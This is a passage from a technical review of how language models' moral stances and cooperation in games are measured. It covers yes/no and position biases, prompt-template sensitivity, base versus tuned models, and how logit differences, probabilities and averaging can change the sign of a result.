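For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91 and d₂ was about −0.48, so the word term is −0.70 and the position term −0.21. Both terms are negative because the model favoured "no" and favoured whichever answer came second. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly half of these questions, since every approve question has a matching oppose question. Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" to about 5% of them when "yes" came first and about 26% when it came second. Only 43% of the planned groups of matched prompts had a readable answer in every cell, so the sizes of the two terms are less certain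 than their signs.

### Letters in place of yes and no

The word term could come from a preference for the token "no" or from a preference for giving a negative verdict, whatever token expresses it. To tell these apart, Huang kept the approve and oppose questions but had the models answer with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Half the prompts swapped the letters, and half listed the negative answer first. Over the eight combinations of question, letter and order, the stance and any preference for a letter or a position cancel, leaving verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative or negative verdict itself.

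The table compares two models without reasoning. Positive values favour "yes", the first position or the affirmative verdict.

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Bias with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Position term | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Word term | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Verdict attachment, measured with A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's bias came almost entirely from the word and its position. This also helps answer the objection that the method overlooks a reasonable possibility, that a model neither approves of an action nor opposes it. Such a model would answer "no" to both questions, whether it replied with the word or with the letter for "no". Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear tendency to pick the letter for "no" in both, although only 11 dilemmas had enough readable answers for this comparison.

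GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary check with opposite questions, because it answered "yes" about as often as "no". When letters replaced the words, it chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, and its verdict attachment had a 95% interval of +0.27 to +0.58. Four other pairs of labels, including numerals and Chinese words, gave similar values at all three reasoning settings, between +0.16 and +0.42, so the attachment is not a preference for the letter A.

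Huang interprets these results as evidence of a bias that the yes-or-no format hides. If the effects were additive, the word "no" would need an opposite effect of about 0.45 to bring the total near zero. The results with Chinese words offer little support for such a cancellation, because GPT-5.6-Luna had a verdict attachment of +0.36 but almost no preference for either word (+0.02). The attachment may instead arise only when a prompt assigns a code to each verdict, in which case the ordinary yes-or-no question would contain no hidden bias.

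Reasoning changed the components by different amounts. With up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's bias with "yes" first shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. In GPT-5.6-Luna, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at low reasoning effort and +0.22 at high effort, while the bias in the ordinary format stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. Of the 23 configurations, 20 had at least one bias above 0.05 that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

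### The wording of the opposite question

A researcher can reverse "Do you approve of cooperating?" by asking "Do you oppose cooperating?" or by asking about the other action. Huang reran the full set of prompts on three models using the second method, so that "yes" endorses a different action in each version of the question.

With the letters A and B, GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval then included zero. Its word term moved away from zero, from −0.03 to −0.29. An ordinary check would therefore have passed the model with one pair of questions and flagged it with the other. The two Claude models' word terms also became more negative, from −0.70 to −0.85 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.40 to −0.58 for Haiku 4.5.

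These changes were much larger than the variation Huang found in the models' average stances when repeating identical prompts days or weeks later. The verdict attachment of +0.42 therefore describes how GPT-5.6-Luna responds to one kind of reversal, and a study that used the other kind would have reached a different conclusion.

### Ratings and free text

Averaging over opposite questions gives the right stance only if the biases cancel. Huang checked this with two measures that do not require an answer of "yes", "no" or a letter.

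For the first check, the models rated each course separately. The 24 versions of the rating question differed in the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of it meant approval, the wording (acceptable, right or should) and the course rated. The stance θ is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of its alternative, on a scale from −1 to +1. Estimates from different versions typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the bias in yes-or-no answers reached 0.91.

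Most of this variation came from the form of the question. In the median configuration, only about 10% came from randomness between repeated answers to the same prompt, so sampling one rating question more times would have helped much less than asking more versions of it.

For the second check, the models stated in their own words what they would do, and a separate model classified each reply. Huang used classifiers from two model families on 23,035 replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Their few disagreements were about whether a reply stated a decision.

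In the median configuration, the stances from free text correlated at 0.87 with both the ratings and the averaged yes-or-no answers. This is good evidence that all three measures rank the dilemmas in much the same order. It is weaker evidence that they agree on the point of indifference, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged but could change the sign of a logit difference near zero.

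### Why a firm stance hides a bias

A bias has little effect on sampled answers when the model strongly favours one side. Huang describes the relationship with a fitted curve:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

The function σ turns a logit difference into a two-token probability. The stance from the ratings is θ, and m is how far the wording shifts that stance. The parameter s describes how gradually the answers change with the stance. When s is small, the model switches abruptly from almost always rejecting a course to almost always choosing it.

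The two members of a pair have log-odds of (θ + m)/s and (θ − m)/s, which differ by 2m/s whatever the stance. But the gap in probability shrinks as the stance moves away from zero, as the table shows for an offset m/s of 1 logit.

| Stance θ/s | Log-odds of the pair | Probabilities | Gap b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | +1 and +3 | 0.73 and 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 5 | +4 and +6 | 0.982 and 0.998 | 0.016 |

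So the same offset produces a gap of 0.46 near indifference and 0.016 when the stance is 5 logits. At that stance, sampling a hundred answers to each question would usually not reveal the bias.

Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash had similar fitted offsets, at −1.1 and −1.2 logits, although their word terms of −0.40 and −0.06 suggest that Haiku was far more biased. Gemini 3 Flash strongly favored one side in most of the dilemmas, and only three were close enough to indifference for a bias to show, so its fitted offset rests on little evidence. The evidence for robustness is better for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, because 17 of its 18 dilemmas were near indifference and its fitted m for the word was still only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09.

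The choice of scenarios affects the size of a bias for the same reason. Lee and colleagues selected their 218 scenarios because a model prompted to represent different moral philosophies gave conflicting answers to them. The eight models answered "no" to both questions in an average of 30% of pairs from these scenarios, compared with 12% from a random sample of the rejected scenarios. If the selected scenarios were closer to indifference, the fitted curve would predict a higher rate for them.

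Huang also tested whether the curve could predict bias on new dilemmas. When fitted to Haiku 4.5's answers on the original dilemmas, the curve predicted a word term of −0.44 on ten new ones, and the observed value was −0.49. It predicted a position term of −0.37, and the observed value was −0.32. However, its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and for position the average from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate than the curve.

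### From moral dilemmas to games

Huang's main results come from sampled answers to moral dilemmas, so they do not show how strongly the word "yes", its position or the affirmative verdict affects a logit readout of a prisoner's dilemma. For that reason, and because −0.70 and +0.42 are averages of probabilities rather than logits, a researcher cannot subtract either figure from a game's logit difference.

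They do suggest that the effects could be large enough to change the sign of a reading. A given offset moves probabilities most when the model is indifferent between the two answers, so a word term of −0.70 requires an offset of at least 1.7 logits if the offset is the same in every dilemma. The three prisoner's dilemma readings by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ranged from −0.43 to +1.52. If the question were "Will you cooperate?", an offset of 1.7 logits towards "no" would make even the highest negative.

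Some evidence suggests that sampled answers and logits agree at the moment of answering. For two open-weight models, Huang compared the log-odds of sampled answers with the log-odds computed from the answer tokens' logits. At temperature 1, the sampled log-odds should rise by one unit for each unit of the computed log-odds. The slopes were 1.00 for Nemotron 3 Nano and 1.11 for Qwen3.6-35B. If the ten commercial models behave the same way, their yes-no biases would also appear in their logits.

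Logits show the 2-logit gap in the table equally well at every stance, so a single forward pass on each question could reveal an offset that sampled answers would miss in a model with firm views. The offset still has to be measured on the game prompt itself, because corrections often transfer poorly. Bhatt and Ivanova corrected the lean towards "no" by subtracting each answer's average log-probability over a small balanced sample. When they applied a correction from one model or prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. Between sets of questions, the figure was 22%.

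Their method also needs questions with known answers, so that "yes" is right as often as "no". A game has no right answer, but asking opposite questions provides a similar balance by making "yes" stand for each action equally often. Replacing "yes" and "no" with labelled options does not avoid the problem, since labels also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements.

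Huang's experiment with reworded questions is the closest evidence on asking a model directly about its move. The natural opposite of "Will you cooperate?" is "Will you defect?", which changes the action asked about, not the verb from "approve" to "oppose". All three models leaned towards "no" on pairs of this kind. If the same happened in a game, "Will you cooperate?" would understate a model's cooperation and "Will you defect?" would overstate it. The effect could be smaller in a game, because both options in a moral dilemma usually do some harm or break a rule, which gives a model a reason to reject each of them.

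## How the prompt template and the sample of prompts change the result

Even when a researcher balances labels, positions and verdicts, the logit difference can still depend on the rest of the prompt. Most of that text is the prompt template, and the rest is the games and invented histories inserted into it. Most studies use a single template, so it affects every measurement, and averaging over more games does not remove its effect.

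### What a template fixes

*What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026; title as of the May 2026 version) includes the full text of its prisoner's dilemma prompt. The table lists the parts of the prompt other than the action names and how each could affect a readout.

| Part of the template | What their prompt has | How it can move the logit difference |
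|---|---|---|
| Role and goal | A "rational agent" that should maximise its own total payoff | Favours whichever action the model considers selfish |
| Payoffs | A grid, with the player's own payoff first in each cell | The model has to compare the right cells, and mutual cooperation comes first |
| Separators | A slash between the actions and bars between the columns | Change the tokens the model reads, and sometimes which answer token fits |
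| History | One line per round, with both players' moves | Repeats the action names in a pattern that the model may continue |
| Closing line | Think step by step, then answer in one word | Affects whether an action is a likely next token |
| Chat template | Missing from the readouts, present in the sampled games | Affects whether the next token continues the user's text or starts a reply |

A model that follows the role statement's instruction to maximise its own payoff should defect in a single round, so a negative logit difference may reflect the instruction rather than the model's own tendency to defect.

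The answer layout and closing line of a multiple-choice prompt can have very large effects on measured accuracy. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks in two layouts. In the first, they listed lettered options, ended with a cue such as "Answer:", and compared the probabilities of the letters. In the second, they gave only the question or an unfinished text and compared the probabilities of the full answers, adjusted for length. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, average accuracy was 77.8% with the lettered list and 41.5% without it. On HellaSwag, where the model continues a short scene, it was 34.4% with the list and 70.8% without it. Ten worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

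The scoring method changed along with the layout, so the layout may not account for the whole gap. But the layout of cooperation prompts varies in the same way. Some list two options, like a quiz, and others end with an unfinished sentence, such as "In this round I choose to", for the model to continue.

### Formats that mean the same thing

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy changes when only a prompt's punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering change. Its tool, FormatSpread, generates formats from a grammar. The basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The grammar joins fields with line breaks or other marks and can number a list of options in several styles.

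Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors. For example, "PASSAGE" can replace "Passage", and a line break can replace the bars between two fields, but "Text" cannot replace "Passage". Further rules exclude layouts that people are unlikely to write.

The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Testing every format on every question would be expensive, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best of several options with few trials:

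1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its possible accuracy.
2. Draw one value from each distribution, and test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
3. Update that format's distribution with the number of right and wrong answers, and repeat.

Half the budget goes to finding the best format, and the other half to finding the worst by choosing the lowest draw instead.

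Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the largest 56. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in another format 14% of the time.

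These models are several generations old, and some researchers have since argued that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. But the main results take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, which is similar to the readout in cooperation studies.

A researcher can adapt FormatSpread to games by replacing accuracy with the average logit difference. Testing twenty formats on a hundred histories each takes 2,000 forward passes, so Thompson sampling is usually unnecessary. Adding formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread from ten formats is not comparable with one from a hundred. The action labels should also stay the same across formats. FormatSpread can change how options are numbered, which in a game would mix label preferences with the effect of layout.

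### A bound on the difference between two prompts

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why prompts with the same meaning give different outputs. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two such prompts, the vectors that represent them after a given layer. Let π(y | h) be the probability that the rest of the model assigns to token y given hidden state h. The argument has four steps.

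1. Write the change in log-probability as Δ log π = log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀).
2. Approximate it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near h₀:

   Δ log π = g · Δh + remainder

   Here Δh = h₁ − h₀, and the gradient g gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each coordinate of h₀.
3. Drop the remainder, on the assumption that prompts with the same meaning have nearby hidden states.
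4. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths:

   |Δ log π| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The same steps work for a logit difference if g is the gradient for the cooperate token minus the gradient for the defect token.

Liu and Chu measured the length of the gradient and the distance between equivalent prompts in small models, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset. In Llama 3.2 3B, on ARC-Challenge, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the product of the two tended to rise. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models instead move equivalent prompts further apart, so nothing forces the outputs to agree.

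Under the bound, the output can change more when an edit moves the hidden state further. In one comparison on Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Reordering or misaligning a template's tokens moved it more than replacing a word with a synonym. Within each model family, a higher average bound was also associated with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

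However, a large bound does not imply a large change in the logit difference, because the bound ignores direction. The first-order change is ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. For two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions, the absolute value of cos θ is typically about 0.018. If the bound were 7 logits, the change would then typically be only about 0.13 logits.

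Dropping the remainder creates the opposite problem, because the true change could then exceed the supposed bound. The remainder is negligible only when the hidden states are close together, and a distance of 70 may be too large for that.

The contrast with the image classifier is also weaker than it looks. The researchers scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and part of its growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. Better support for the account comes from a more direct test, in which prompt sensitivity fell when the researchers forced the difference between two prompts' hidden states to zero at a chosen layer.

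Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's logit than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This may not hold for logit differences, because a template that raises every logit by 2 adds to the variation in the correct answer's logit without changing any logit difference. To find out whether a game's wording matters more than its payoffs, a researcher would have to repeat the analysis on logit differences.

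### Payoffs as numbers or as rankings

A prompt can give a game's payoffs as numbers or only describe which outcomes each player prefers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* compared these versions in a single-round prisoner's dilemma whose prompt also states how similar the two players' decision-making is. Most models in that study defect at low similarity and cooperate at high similarity, so an effect of presentation can appear as a change in the similarity level at which they switch.

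| Change to the prompt | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| All payoffs multiplied by 3 or 10 | No change in the overall pattern |
| 3 or 7 extra points when the other player cooperates | Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperate almost always from 10–30% similarity, instead of 60–80% |
| Rankings instead of numbers | The same overall pattern, but much lower rates at the similarity scores where models switch |

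The extra points change the incentives, so that row serves as a comparison for the other two. In the standard game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and cooperating alone gives 0. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating scores 2s on average and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. With 3 extra points, mutual cooperation gives 5 and the threshold falls to 20%. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the threshold at 50%, and the models behaved accordingly.

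When the models received rankings, they usually wrote their own numerical payoffs into their reasoning, most often the standard ones. This may be why the overall pattern held. Rankings could have a larger effect on logits read before any reasoning, because the model has no chance to write down such numbers first. The study drew only ten answers per condition, so it could have missed small shifts.

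A small change of wording affected some models much more than the scale of the payoffs did. The researchers replaced "similar" with "different" and reversed the percentages, so that 80% similar became 20% different. Gemma 4 31B, which had cooperated fully at high similarity, now did so only when the players were 0% different. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had cooperated up to 70% of the time, now always defected. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed.

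### When the prompts or the code change

Even within one template, the invented histories can affect the result. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos first generated them without a fixed seed, the number that makes a random generator produce the same output each time. They later switched to a fixed set of prompts, corrected their code and listed what had changed.

| Measurement | Earlier value | Corrected value |
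|---|---|---|
| Peak probability of "Cooperate" across layers, Llama-3-8B | about 0.80 | 0.952 |
| Correlation between clamp value and probability of "Cooperate", Llama-3-8B | 0.725 | 1.000 |
| Final probability of "Cooperate", Llama-3-70B | 0.452 | 0.821 |

The peak rose from about +1.4 to +3.0 logits. The researchers attribute the lower peak to the prompts that the unseeded generator happened to draw. But two independent samples with fixed seeds agreed to within 0.012 at every reported point, and the old and new peaks differ by more than ten times that amount. The old generator may therefore have used very few prompts or a different mix of histories.

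The correlation comes from a clamping experiment, in which the researchers set the model's value along one direction in the layer 22 residual stream to 20 levels from −30 to +30 and measured the probability of "Cooperate" at each level. When they used the same prompts at every level, the probability rose at each step, from 0.000 to 0.925, for a rank correlation of 1.000. If the histories differ between levels, those differences can make the probability fall from one level to the next even though it would rise on any single prompt. Reusing the same prompts removes this noise, but it does not show that the model would respond the same way to other prompts.

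The direction depended heavily on the prompts used to extract it. When the researchers extracted it again from three new sets of prompts, the three results were nearly identical to one another and almost perpendicular to the original. Clamping the original direction at +30 gave "Cooperate" a probability of 0.925, while the new ones gave it between 0.081 and 0.506. Agreement between new samples therefore does not guarantee that they reproduce an earlier result.

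For Llama-3-70B, the correction changed the sign of the final logit difference, from −0.19 to +1.52. The earlier code used different prompts and skipped the model's final normalisation when it converted intermediate layers into token scores. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Omitting the division changes only the size of a logit difference, but omitting the weights can change both its size and its sign. Because the code skipped this step for intermediate layers, the new prompts are the more likely reason the final value changed. The researchers now check in every run that the last point of the curve equals the model's actual output.

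Another error made switching off individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, appear to have no effect. The earlier code never actually switched them off, so the published results were seven copies of the unmodified reading. The new version first switches off a whole layer and confirms that the reading changes.

The results of sampled games varied too. In the May version, Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.84 on the researchers' 0-to-2 scale of distance from equilibrium when it reasoned before answering, which means about 92% cooperation if both players cooperated equally often. The later version reports an average of 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.75 over ten runs, so a single run could show almost full cooperation or almost none. Llama-3-8B's score for immediate answers fell from 1.24 to 0.045, or from about 62% cooperation to 2%. The standard deviation over 15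 runs was only 0.010, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the prompts or the procedure probably changed as well.

### With and without the chat template

In many chat templates, the reply starts on a new line, so the natural answer token has no leading space. A plain-text prompt has no boundary between message and reply, so an instruction-tuned model may continue the user's message.

This happened in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's plain-text readouts. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct continued the prompt with its top-scoring token at each step, it wrote "Please respond with your answer. I". So the researchers were comparing "Cooperate" with "Defect" at a point where the most likely next word was "Please".

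Clamping at +30 raised the two-token probability of "Cooperate" from 0.389 to 0.926, moving the readout from a leaning towards defection to a strong leaning towards cooperation. The model did not start its text by naming an action in either case. With clamping, the text began "Please make a decision, and we".

The sampled games used the chat template, unlike the readouts, so the researchers describe the match between readouts and behaviour as only directional. The games that asked for an immediate answer also had a different closing line from the readouts. A researcher could separate the effects of these two differences by taking the readout with each closing line, both with and without the chat template.

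### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Plain text suits a base model and a chat template suits its instruction-tuned version, so no single format is equally natural for both. If both models get the chat template, the base model has to process special tokens that may be nearly absent from its training data. If each model gets its own format, the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the format.

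Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used plain-text prompts for both the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. In the base model, the probability of "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by layer 13 and peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28. It stayed high through the final layer, where the tuned model's probability dropped. They conclude that tuning restrains a cooperative tendency that the base model already has.

The claim that tuning restrains cooperation is uncertain, because the tuned model was prompted in an unfamiliar plain-text format and both curves came from the earlier, unseeded prompts. Repeating the tuned model's readout with its chat template would show whether the final drop depends on the plain-text format.

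*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared training stages by sampling choices instead. It covered seven families of open-weight models, each with a base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200-round games, writing a short rationale before every move. The table shows cooperation rates in per cent in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates gives up some points and the other two receive twice that amount in total. The models could see the last 40 rounds.

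| Family | Base | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.8 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 96.1 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| InternLM2-7B | 41.7 | 28.7 | 31.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| Mistral / Zephyr 7B | 50.0 | 26.1 | 13.7 |
| Average | 52.9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |

On average, the tuned models cooperated much less than the base models, which matches the direction of the Llama-3-8B readout. But few of the base models were close to their average of 52.9%. Three cooperated in more than 80% of rounds, and two almost never did.

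Several base models also did not respond to the payoffs. When Liu and colleagues halved the return on each contribution in a common-fund game, the Llama 3.1 base model still contributed about 98% of the time. The contribution rate fell from 51% to 26% in the version fine-tuned on examples, and from 45% to 18% in the version trained further. The base model's steady rate is therefore weak evidence of a preference for cooperating. The model may be repeating a label from its history, or the format may bring out a preference for a label or position.

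The sampling settings could also make modest preferences look absolute. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 0.8. If the software applies the temperature before this cutoff, a logit difference of just under +1 after the rationale is enough to make the model cooperate every time.

Tuning sometimes raised cooperation rather than reducing it. In the common-fund game, the final Zephyr model contributed in 84 to 91% of rounds, compared with about 48% for its base model. In the Nemotron family, a later stage of training to follow instructions raised average cooperation across five games from 39% to 53%, above the base model's 46%.

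The same wording also affects models differently at different training stages. In a separate test with identical past records, Liu and colleagues told the models either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. In a game about a shared resource, telling the models that another round was likely raised restraint by 6 percentage points in the base models, 14 in the models fine-tuned on examples and 25 in those trained further. The difference in cooperation between a base model and its tuned version therefore depends on which instructions the template contains.

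A researcher can avoid part of this problem by comparing how much each model's logit difference shifts when the payoffs change, because any constant effect of the format cancels out. The comparison would still be unfair if the format kept one model from using the payoffs at all.

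## How normalisation and averaging change the sign and size

After fixing the prompts and answer tokens, a researcher still has to turn the model's scores into a single number. Some methods only change the scale of the result. Others subtract a baseline, divide by length or average over prompts, and any of these can make a model that leans towards cooperation appear to lean towards defection.

### Four scales for one reading

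The logit difference (LD) and the two-token probability (p) depend only on the two answer tokens. Research on the internals of language models also uses two other measures. The probability difference subtracts full-vocabulary probabilities, without rescaling them first:

PD = P(cooperate) − P(defect)

The scaled score places a reading between two reference prompts:

S = (LD − LD₀) / (LD₁ − LD₀)

LD₀ is the logit difference on a prompt that should produce defection, and LD₁ is the logit difference on a prompt that should produce cooperation. A model scores 0 when its logit difference equals LD₀ and 1 when it equals LD₁.

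A hypothetical example uses one model and one game in three templates. The quiz template lists the options and ends with "Answer:", the story stops before a character's decision, and the dialogue ends where a character is about to speak. Each template also has reference prompts, with the payoffs changed so that either defecting (LD₀) or cooperating (LD₁) is clearly better.

| Template | P(cooperate) | P(defect) | LD₀ | LD₁ |
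|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.48 | 0.32 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Story | 0.06 | 0.02 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Dialogue | 0.009 | 0.001 | +1.4 | +3.0 |

The four measures give three different rankings.

| Template | LD | p | PD | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | +0.41 | 0.60 | +0.160 | 0.70 |
| Story | +1.10 | 0.75 | +0.040 | 0.30 |
| Dialogue | +2.20 | 0.90 | +0.008 | 0.50 |

The logit difference and the two-token probability give the same ranking, as they always do for single prompts. Neither measure depends on the answer mass, so the dialogue ranks first even though the model names an action there only 1% of the time.

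The probability difference depends on the answer mass m as well as on the preference:

PD = m × (2p − 1)

On a single prompt, the probability difference has the same sign as the logit difference, but a small answer mass shrinks it. The dialogue has the strongest preference but the smallest probability difference, because its answer mass is 80 times smaller than the quiz's. A reader can't tell from a probability difference of +0.008 alone whether the model is almost indifferent or rarely names an action.

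The scaled score does not mark the point at which the model finds "cooperate" and "defect" equally likely. The story template scores 0.30, closer to the defection reference, although the model gives "cooperate" three times the probability of "defect". If all three templates shared one pair of reference prompts, the scaled score would rank them in the same order as the logit difference.

One way to keep preference and answer mass apart is to report both as log-odds. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for pairs of opposite completions in *Why Steering Works*. Their preference log-odds are the logit difference between the two completions. Their utility log-odds are log[m / (1 − m)], where m is the answer mass, which would give +1.39 for the quiz, −2.44 for the story and −4.60 for the dialogue. As they altered two models' internal values more strongly, the preference log-odds at first rose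 almost in a straight line, while the utility log-odds fell from a peak near zero strength, a fall that the logit difference alone would not have shown.

### Logits or probabilities

A common reason to prefer logits is that probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models expect a person or a thing after phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the". They compared several measures and chose a logit difference, partly because the probability differences were compressed.

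Shi used logits for the same reason, since 59% of the moral judgments had a probability below 0.1. The further a two-token probability is below 0.1, the less it changes when the logit difference increases by a given amount. For example, adding 2 to the logit difference raises a probability of 0.01 to only 0.07, but raises 0.09 to 0.42.

Large shifts in logits can also leave most answers unchanged. Shi took a vector that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences and added it to a model's residual stream. The average logit difference shifted by 0.6 to 2.9, depending on question type, but accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%. Logit differences are better for detecting such an effect, though accuracy better reflects its practical importance.

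Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Beyond Patching*. They looked for the components behind twelve language tasks in two small models, and report probability differences alongside logit differences. They write that logits can mislead when other tokens take up an unusual share of the probability or when prompts differ greatly in total probability. They consider the probability difference easier to compare across such prompts because it always lies between −1 and +1.

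This argument is only partly right for measuring cooperation. The probability difference measures how much more often the next token will be "Cooperate" than "Defect", but it is less comparable across prompts as a measure of preference, because it changes with the answer mass even when the odds between the two actions stay the same. In the example, the quiz scores far higher than the dialogue only because their answer masses differ.

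In real experiments, the choice of scale can also change which tokens appear to matter more. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts by copying internal values at different tokens of the subject's name. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise, the total effect at the last token was 1.74 times the effect at the middle tokens in probability, but 0.77 times in logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping in other words, the last token had the larger effect on both scales, by a factor of 4.33 on one and 1.22 on the other.

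Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. With two answer tokens and without averaging over prompts, the logit difference and the probability difference can rank two prompts in opposite orders only if the prompts differ in answer mass, the total probability of the two tokens.

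### When the reference prompts are close together

A scaled score becomes unstable when its two reference readings are almost equal. If the references are 0.1 apart, a change of 0.05 in the logit difference moves the score by half its nominal range.

Zhang and colleagues tested methods on a task where the model had to complete a range of years with a later year. They scaled their results so that 1 and 0 stood for two reference runs. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, every method gave scores outside the range from 0 to 1, some above 1.5 and others below −0.5. Even a random ordering of the components did so. They attribute this to the small gap between the reference runs. The same task gave stable scores in GPT-2 Small.

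The references can also be in the wrong order. Suppose a model has a logit difference of +0.5 on the prompt that should produce defection and −0.5 on the prompt that should produce cooperation. If a new reading then rises from 0 to +0.4, the scaled score falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the model has moved towards cooperation. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids this reversal by dividing by the absolute value of the gap. A higher logit difference then always gives a higher score, but when the references are in the wrong order, the cooperation reference scores −1 instead of 1. Readers can spot either problem if both reference readings are printed beside the score.

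### Averaging before or after the conversion

Although the logit difference and the two-token probability favour the same answer on each prompt, their averages over several prompts can favour different answers. For example, if five prompts have logit differences (cooperate minus defect) of +6, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the mean logit difference is +0.4, which favours cooperation, but the mean probability of cooperating is about 0.41, which favours defection.

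| Summary of the five prompts | Value | Apparent leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | +0.40 | Cooperation |
| Mean two-token probability | 0.41 | Defection |
| That mean converted to a logit difference | −0.34 | Defection |
| Median logit difference | −1 | Defection |
| Share of prompts that favour "Cooperate" | 20% | Defection |

The two-token probabilities are 0.998 for the first prompt and 0.269 for each of the others. On the logit scale, the first prompt is six times as far from indifference as each of the others, so it outweighs the four combined. On the probability scale, it is only about twice as far, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the other four outweigh it.

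Both means are valid, but they measure different things. The mean probability is the cooperation rate expected from sampling answers to these prompts at temperature 1, if the model always answered with one of the two tokens. The mean logit difference weights every change in log-odds equally, which suits an analysis that adds up the effects of labels, positions and wording. But one extreme prompt can change its sign. Here, leaving out the first prompt changes the mean from +0.40 to −1.

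Using full-vocabulary probabilities can reverse the sign again. If the answer mass is 1 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the others, the mean probability difference is +0.16, because the four prompts that favour defection count for much less.

This matters for published results that give only an average. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's value of +0.36 comes from an average two-token probability of 0.589. The same average could come from 65 prompts at 0.90 and 35 at 0.011, but the mean logit difference would then be −0.15. The sign is more reliable for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because "Defect" scored higher on all 100 of its prompts.

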